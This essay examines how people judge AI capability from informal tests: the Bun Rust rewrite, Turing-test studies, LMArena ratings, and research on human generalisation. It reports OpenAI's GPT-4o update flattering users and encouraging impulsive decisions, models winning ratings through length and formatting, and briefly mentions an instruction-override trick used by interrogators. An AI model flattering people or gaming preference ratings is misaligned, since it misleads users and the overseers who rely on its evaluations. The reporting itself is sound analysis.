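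The tests are stronger evidence that the new version behaves like the old one than that either is free of bugs. They still missed some differences between the two. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, faults that the translation introduced and his team has since fixed. In one, a line of code looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the finished product, so the tests on developers' versions passed while users' programs broke. Sumner says he read much of the code himself, though nobody could have read all of it closely in 11 days.

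Evidence from outside the team is therefore valuable. Willison (2026) found that the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer was already running the Rust version. The software company Prisma repeated a test in which the old version's memory use had kept growing past 900 megabytes, and the new version's use peaked at about 118 megabytes. The stable release came out over the summer. In September, Sumner (2026) announced fixes for another 202 issues in *Bun v1.4.1*, not all of them related to the translation.

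Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, which is hundreds of times longer than any horizon in METR's data. This doesn't show that Claude had a 6,000-hour horizon, because the files averaged about 370 lines, so the job consisted largely of short pieces that different copies could do at the same time. The reviewers, the compiler and the tests also caught many errors before they could accumulate as they did in Tower of Hanoi. Sumner made the overall plan and supervised the process for most of the 11 days.

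In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely thinks other teams could manage a similar rewrite with a motivated engineer who knows the code well, very thorough tests and a large budget. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". One would expect this from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

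Some people dismiss the translation because the old code served as an answer key. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, replies that AI can produce highly complex software whenever people can build a system to verify it. On this view, the old code made the job possible but not trivial. The translation is far more relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI than any drawing of a pelican. But someone had already decided what the program should do, and much valuable work consists of making such decisions.

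### What makes a coding demonstration informative

Long coding tasks are more informative than short ones because some problems, such as keeping thousands of parts consistent, only appear in large programs. Length is better measured by the time a skilled person would need than by lines of code, since a model can write a lot of code very quickly. It also matters whether the task splits into small pieces. Translating 1,448 files, for example, doesn't show that a model could spend months on one problem where each step depends on the last.

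The result also needs an independent check. Ideally, someone other than the model writes the tests before the work starts and keeps some of them hidden, so that the model can't pass them with empty functions. When the model translates an existing program, the tests can come from that program. For new software, someone has to write down what it should do, which a user who judges the result by eye hasn't done.

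Finally, somebody other than the model's maker should choose the task. Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025. He writes that he didn't expect the experiment to succeed, and nothing suggests he picked Bun to make Claude look good. But a company has more reason to publicise a success than a failure, so one success can't show how often such projects fail. Users' demonstrations have the same problem, because people mostly share the games that worked.

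| Demonstration | Time a person would need | Check on the result | Who chose the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican on a bicycle | Unknown, but short | A viewer's impression | Willison |
| Game from one prompt | Often a few hours | A minute of play | The user |
| Time-horizon tasks | Up to many hours | Fixed scoring | METR |
| Developer trial | Mostly one to two hours | The developer's own review | The developers |
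| Bun in Rust | About three engineer-years, on Sumner's estimate | Existing tests, then outside users | An employee of the model's maker |

None of these demonstrations uses a very long, strictly checked task that came from outside the demonstration. A programmer could come closer by giving a model a job from their own to-do list that would take a colleague several days, writing the tests in advance, and recording all the time spent on prompts, checks and repairs. The results of several such jobs, including the failures, would be good evidence of how well the model can do similar programming work, but weaker evidence about work for which nobody can write tests.

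## Judging a model by talking to it

People who judge a model by chatting with it rely on their own impression, because no test suite can check whether a conversation went well. But they can ask whatever they like and follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed riddle doesn't allow. Researchers and companies have collected many of these impressions, and the data show a good deal about what the impressions measure.

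### A five-minute imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes what we now call the Turing test. Turing also predicted that, around the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not his criterion for passing.

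Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each interrogator chatted with another participant and a machine in side-by-side windows for at most five minutes, then had to say which was the human. The median game was eight messages long.

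The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to pass for human, and they gave it background such as recent news. In some games they also told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. For comparison they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

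| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score near 50% probably doesn't mean that the interrogators were guessing, because they picked the real person over ELIZA about three times in four.

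The scores don't rank the machines by ability. GPT-4o can write programs and ELIZA can do little more than rephrase what a user types, yet they scored about the same. The same GPT-4.5 model scored twice as high with a persona as without one. GPT-4o might also have done far better with a persona. In an earlier study that Jones and Bergen cite, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time, though they had no human to compare it with.

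The test is normally harder for a machine when the interrogator can compare it with a real person. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time. Players with a single partner have to compare that partner with their own idea of how people write. *Who are you?* describes a game of this kind, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They correctly identified 68% of their partners overall but only 60% of the bots.

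Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with 205 Prolific workers and games fixed at 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 passed for human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to help judges identify the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is too few games to show that the judges did no better than chance, because 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 35% to 69%.

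### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation, and some wrote that they could "just tell".

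Interrogators were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, probably because the models' training text is full of people describing experiences such as being in love. Interrogators who often used chatbots or knew more about language models did no better than the others.

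In Turing tests, one of the most reliable signs that a participant was human was that they didn't know something. A machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to pass. Similarly, some interrogators mistook ELIZA for a person because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, specifically how well a machine matches what the interrogator expects of people and departs from what the interrogator expects of machines. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could be judged human more often than real people were. GPT-4.5 wasn't strictly indistinguishable from them, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The researchers don't think that slang alone can produce a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in half of its games. That is a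 fair point, and ELIZA could not have met that standard. But eight messages of small talk leave little room for anything difficult, and none of the main definitions of AGI requires a system to seem human. A pass is much better evidence that a model could impersonate someone online, which Jones and Bergen treat as a practical danger in its own right.

### From votes to a rating

On the website LMArena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the first nine months, and found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgments.

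This removes several weaknesses of a private chat. Voters can't favour a company they like unless they recognise its model's style, and one unlucky answer hardly matters among thousands. Voters also write their own prompts, so developers can't obtain a fixed list of questions in advance.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves for ranking players in sports and games. Each language model m has a strength ξₘ, and the probability that a voter prefers model m to model n is

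P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ))

If m is stronger by 0.5, it should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 62% of its contests with n. If n is in turn stronger than a third model by 0.5, the formula predicts that m will beat the third model 73% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and the site converts them to the scale commonly used for chess ratings, where a gap of 0.5 is about 87 points.

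### Length, lists and emojis

In 2024 the leaderboard had some odd results. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked very high, while Claude ranked lower than its users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, put this down partly to presentation. The analysts added style to the formula, so that the log-odds of a win became, in simplified form,

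log-odds(m beats n) = ξₘ − ξₙ + β × (difference in style)

where β is how strongly voters respond to a feature such as length. The strengths then compare the models as if their answers had been equally long and similarly formatted, and the ranking changed. Length had by far the largest effect, according to the fuller account on Arena, as the site now calls itself. Headings, lists and bold type mattered less. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive.

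The adjustment can't show how much of this is bias. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful content, and correcting for length then removes credit the model earned. Experiments in which researchers control the faults in each answer are more informative. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When the researchers had raters score accuracy and other qualities separately, language models became better judges of accuracy but crowd workers did not improve significantly, perhaps because a separate accuracy score doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the error.

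*From Lists to Emojis* found that human raters, and the models that learn from them, prefer answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Developers can take advantage of this preference, since the paper notes that language models that use such formatting can climb leaderboards, including LMArena's.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of letting large companies do this systematically. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in the run-up to Llama 4's release. A company could keep these results private and publish only the version that scored best.

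Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is probably due partly to luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

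LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism that a company can publish the luckier score. LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points (the paper gives inconsistent figures), but LMArena replies that the simulations used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

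A rough calculation gives a figure in between. The Cohere copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. With margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good versions would typically score about 20 points too high. That advantage corresponds to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%, which could move a model several places up the ranking but would make little difference to a user. LMArena is also right that this part of the gain disappears with further voting.

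Some differences between versions of a model are real, so a company that tests 27 of them learns which one voters like best. The Decoder reports that LMArena considers it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is a reasonable aim for a product, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the rating as a measure of general ability, because a model can become more likeable without becoming more capable. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

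Singh and colleagues tested how far the two can diverge. They trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that conversations from the site made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They had GPT-4o compare the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site.

| Share of data from the site | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B | Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions |
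|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment. ArenaHard scores closely track the site's rankings, but that correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for one trained on the site's own data. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on the kind of prompt people type into LMArena without answering exam questions any better.

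Those prompts are less varied than one might expect. Of the prompts from December 2024 that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. In an older sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The researchers think that the many software developers who use the site submit too many puzzles, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". An LMArena rating is therefore partly an average of other people's informal tests.

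LMArena answered that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and promised to mark some scores as provisional. If a model had more than ten private versions in testing at once, its score would be marked provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release.

### The update that flattered its users

Voters' taste for pleasing answers affects little more than the ranking on a leaderboard, but in late April 2025 a similar taste affected ChatGPT itself. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

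OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the company ran automated evaluations of the new version's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also gave the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Finally, experts at the company talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check".

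The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone, and it went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It has since called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' vibe checks.

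The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. None of the evaluations made before launch specifically measured flattery. The A/B test involved real users, but it partly counted their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. Flattery also does its harm slowly. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and regret the advice only months later. OpenAI admitted in its first post on the episode that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

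The experts had several advantages over a casual user. They were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages flattery. They could therefore compare an answer with a standard, while most users can only judge whether they like it. They also spent a lot of time with each new model before its launch, so they knew how earlier versions had behaved and could notice a change. Because their job was to assess the answers, they were probably less swayed by praise than a user who had come for advice.

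Judging by Jones and Bergen's interrogators, general familiarity with chatbots would not have been enough. OpenAI says that none of the experts explicitly flagged the problem, sycophancy, in this round of testing, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. It says some of the experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often experts have had the same feeling about a model that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how reliable their unease is as a warning.

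Even so, this is the strongest case for informal judgment among the tests described so far, because the experts' impression was right and the measurements didn't detect the problem. The experts were judging only whether the model talked to people as it should, so their conversations were direct samples of the behaviour in question, and they didn't have to infer anything about its intelligence. A user who decides after a pleasant chat that AGI is near has to infer much more, with no comparable standard and no long experience of earlier versions under the same conditions.

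OpenAI responded by giving conversations with experts more weight. It said it would block a launch over problems of this kind even when the A/B tests looked good, and that it might let volunteers try some updates early. It also began adding flattery evaluations to its pre-launch checks. If the company had had such an evaluation in April, it could have tested the experts' suspicion instead of choosing between their impression and its test results.

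## How people generalise from one answer

To judge how far a model is from AGI, a tester has to infer from a few answers how well the model would answer other questions. Several research groups have studied how people make that inference and how often it is wrong.

### Who tests models, and on what

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly all were AI specialists or had other technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Because the volunteers were enthusiasts, these figures probably overstate how common such testing is among the public.

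The volunteers mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. When asked what they looked for, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted the way they work. The researchers also collected 40 public model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and recorded what each tester tried and how they judged the answers.

They then ran an experiment to find out how much a tester's choices matter. They took programming problems from a benchmark and described four kinds of user, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have phrased it. Other language models then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise the judges chose on qualities such as clarity and tone. The table gives the share of comparisons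 that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from the same company.

| User | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

Personalising the prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner. GPT-5.1 tended to answer the original problems with a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-style explanations. A beginner would want the explanations, but the original prompts contained no sign that the user was a beginner. Two people can therefore test the same two models and accurately report opposite results.

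The main weakness of this experiment is that the judges were language models, and two of the three were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves. Six graduate students checked a small sample. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but their check on the personalised prompts was inconclusive, so there is no firm evidence that people's preferences would have reversed in the same way.

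### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a single answer. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer some question x correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question, x′, and could revise the estimate. The measure is the difference between the two:

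change in belief = (belief about x after seeing the answer to x′) − (belief about x before)

The human generalisation function is the researchers' name for the rule that takes people from the observed answer to the new belief. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks covering subjects such as law, chemistry, arithmetic and logic. They didn't name the model, so the participants' opinions of particular companies should have had little influence.

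When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs changed no beliefs. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, shouldn't affect anyone's view of its arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of judgments that showed no change, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then mostly used those pairs. The full set of judgments therefore can't show how often people generalise in ordinary use.

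People seem to generalise consistently, because BERT could predict their changes in belief fairly well. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers have more influence than right ones. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change in belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

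In one example, a model answers a basic question about colour. A right answer is unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the model can do difficult chemistry, but a wrong answer may well. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." This would help explain why the strawberry and car wash questions persuaded so many people that AI wasn't intelligent, while a correct answer to either would have impressed few.

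### How a stronger model can do worse

People tend to give a model the tasks they think it can do, so its success in practice depends on those beliefs as well as its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The weaker one answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The stronger one also answers every question about multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first.

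Suppose a user has 300 mathematics questions of three kinds, 100 of them arithmetic. After trying the weaker model, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic and gives it only the arithmetic questions. After trying the stronger model, the user concludes that it can do mathematics in general and gives it all 300.

| | Questions given | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
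| Weaker model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger model | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can, but it has a lower success rate. This couldn't happen on a benchmark, where both models would get the same questions.

Whether the user is worse off depends on how harmful a mistake is, because the stronger model also gave 100 more right answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as −α, the stronger model scores 200 − 100α and the weaker one 100. The user does worse with the stronger model only if α is greater than 1, which might be true for tax returns but probably isn't for a list of ideas.

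The researchers used the same idea to compare eight real models. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, a model is worth using when the chance of a right answer is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. They scored each model by how well people's beliefs would match its answers, giving mistakes more weight at higher thresholds. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379), where the small model Alpaca had the best (0.392).

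The paper concludes that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes are serious, but this evidence is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so it is close to the average doubt people would have felt about those questions. That average was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a gap of one percentage point in a sample of 500 pairs. BERT predicted these levels of doubt, so they weren't measured in people who had used either model. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Alpaca, but they were no easier to foresee.

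A small additional experiment tested whether the same habits work better on people. It used school chemistry questions and logic puzzles that 15 people and some language models had answered. The participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their predictions were more accurate when a person had given the answers. Since they couldn't tell the two apart, they could not apply a different rule to AI, and the same way of generalising worked less well on models. Though the experiment covers only two kinds of question, it is the study's most direct evidence that people's ordinary way of judging one another misleads them about language models.

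### Expecting one general ability

A tester who concludes from one good answer that a model is good at everything is assuming that skill in one area implies skill in others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people assume this more readily about AI than about each other. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

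Workers who never saw the true scores expected a human partner to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they did, and an AI partner to get 3.0 more. Feedback reduced the difference, but after 16 sets with an accurate partner, people still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate human.

To study beliefs about separate topics, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as depending on the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They compared two versions for the partner's estimated score:

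- one ability: score depends on a − d
- an ability for each topic: score depends on aₖ − d

Here d is the difficulty of the set, a is the partner's general ability and aₖ is the partner's ability in topic k. The version with separate abilities fitted the workers' estimates better for both human and AI partners, so people noticed that a partner could be better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more correlated than a person's. After the first round with a weak AI partner, for example, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though they had been underestimating it in mathematics and video games. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

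The researchers chose a language model for each topic to match the human partners' scores, so the AI partners had human strengths and weaknesses, unlike typical AI systems. The experiment therefore shows that people expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's, but not that they are wrong about real models. Whether they are wrong depends on how closely those models' abilities are correlated.

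### Easy failures and difficult successes

People also assume that tasks they find hard are hard for a machine. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) found that people treat an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks humans find hard, as highly informative about its overall performance. This distorted their beliefs and could lead to poor decisions about when to use the AI.

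Generalising from one answer makes sense when we are judging people, and missing an easy question is much stronger evidence of weakness than missing a difficult one. Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong at mathematics and half are weak. If strong pupils miss an easy question 2% of the time and weak ones 40%, a pupil who misses it is 20 times as likely to be weak as strong. If strong pupils miss a difficult question 60% of the time and weak ones 95%, a pupil who misses it is only about 1.6 times as likely to be weak as strong.

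Now suppose that language models' mistakes have nothing to do with what people find difficult, and that strong models miss 20% of all questions while weak ones miss 50%. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the model is weak by 2.5, whether the question was easy or difficult for people. Someone who saw a model fail an easy question and used the ratio of 20 to 1 would be much too sure that the model was weak. Real models' mistakes are probably somewhere between these two cases.

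The style of a wrong answer can have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an abstract by the same two economists about a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost significantly more trust in the AI and used it less when its unhelpful answers were less similar to what a person would expect to hear, even though all the unhelpful answers were equally uninformative. The economists suggest that making an AI seem human can backfire, because it encourages users to judge it as they would a person.

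### Do easy failures put people off?

A newer and larger experiment did not find the expected effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, such as a row of boxes joined by arrows. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams in half of the conditions and the most complex in the other half.

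The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants had a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, because bidding more could lose them money and bidding less could make them miss a good deal.

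More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on difficult ones bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This limits what we can infer from Dreyfuss and Raux's result. Projecting human difficulty onto AI may change what people believe about it without much changing what they do. Anthis and colleagues found some evidence of changed beliefs, since failures on easy problems lowered people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. Such failures may also matter less once people have seen enough to recognise a pattern. These participants watched ten attempts in order of difficulty and then saw a summary, so a tool that failed only on simple diagrams was odd but predictable. Someone who sees a single screenshot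 of a wrong answer can't learn a pattern from it.

Easy failures may still have lowered bids, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 3 cents, as much as two extra errors caused. The bids were also a fairly insensitive measure. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50% between the conditions with the fewest and the most errors, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool. "Easy" also meant only a simpler diagram, and failing to draw three boxes in a row is less startling than failing to count the r's in "strawberry".

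Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures did bid significantly less than those who had seen five difficult ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI can fail at simple things. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

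### Knowing only the average

Even a user with no psychological bias would have trouble with a jagged model if all they knew was its average quality. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans explains why with a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model knows how to do, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones:

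0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who considers an average span of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge based on the first figure and refuse it based on the second. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox. Long spans take up more of the bridge, so a person at a random point is more likely to be on one. A benchmark that counts every span once would make the model look more reliable than users find it.

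The mathematical version places tasks along a line. The model knows the answers at randomly scattered points, λ of them per unit of length, and estimates the answers in between. Gans assumes that the true answer varies irregularly along the line, as a random walk does. The expected squared error at a task between two known points is then

error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

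The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, so a user should expect an error of 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length. If q is the largest average error at which the model is still worth using, a user who can't tell where the gaps are should use it only when q is at least 1/(3λ).

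Someone who can see the gaps can still benefit from a model that is too unreliable to trust everywhere, by using it near the pylons and avoiding it elsewhere. Improving the model doesn't remove the problem. Twice as many pylons would cut the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Errors shrink everywhere but stay just as uneven, so surprising failures can persist even as benchmark scores rise.

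From an informal test, a tester learns something about how a model handles one task and very little about how it handles even similar tasks. To learn where a model is reliable, a user has to try many tasks, and Gans shows that this takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways.

The model is a simplification and includes no data on real users. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may be too pessimistic. Developers can see what people ask about and train language models on those subjects, so the gaps may be mostly in subjects few users ask about. Trick questions have the opposite bias, because people use them to look for gaps.

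### What newer models could change

Many of these results depend on models that are now old. Vafa and colleagues' comparison ended with GPT-4, and the AI partners in the trivia experiment were weaker still. Newer models may no longer make the specific mistakes that people failed to predict. If a new model stopped failing at things people find easy, judging it by human standards would mislead people less, even if they judged it the same way as before.

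The habits may last longer, because they belong to people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) provides the best evidence. It examines choices that have no right answer, such as whether to take a small payment now or a larger one later. Participants made each choice for themselves, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions.

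On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the model, so cautious people expected it to be more cautious than bold people did. Participants with more AI experience projected their tastes about as much as the others and predicted GPT-4o's choices no better.

He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto future models, since two people who predict the same choice differently can't both be right, however good the model is. They are less confident that the gap between the average prediction and GPT-4o's choices will last, because a future model might choose more as people expect.

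In the trivia experiment, by contrast, people's estimates of an AI's score depended little on how well they thought they had done themselves. Both results make sense if people think AI knows more than they do but assume it wants what they would want. Neither experiment tested beliefs about AGI directly. But experience didn't correct people's predictions in He and colleagues' study, and 16 rounds of feedback only partly corrected them in the trivia experiment. Regular use of chatbots therefore probably isn't enough to make someone a good judge of what a model can do.

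## Whether a model's abilities rise and fall together

A narrow test can be good evidence of general ability if models that do well on it also tend to do well on unrelated tests. The online workers in the trivia experiment expected this pattern more from AI than from people. Researchers can check whether such expectations are right, because many models have been tested on the same benchmarks.

### How to find a general factor

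Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation is close to 1 when the same models score high on both tests, and close to 0 when a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Among people, nearly all such correlations are positive, so someone with a large vocabulary is probably also better than average at arithmetic. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it.

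The next step is to find one number per model that summarises as much of the table as possible. In principal component analysis, researchers put all the tests on the same scale and find the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. If every test has a positive weight, this first component is a general factor in the statistical sense. When K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, its share of the variance is

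share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance in scores. It would account for 20% even if the tests were unrelated, because a component can always account for one of the five. With dozens of tests this minimum is much lower, so the same share is stronger evidence that abilities rise and fall together.

Factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, allows for errors specific to one test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that if a benchmark's odd answer format lowers some models' scores, factor analysis can separate this effect from the models' ability, whereas principal component analysis has to treat it as part of that ability.

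### One factor or three?

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found several abilities rather than one. It analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors summarised the results best and together accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text.

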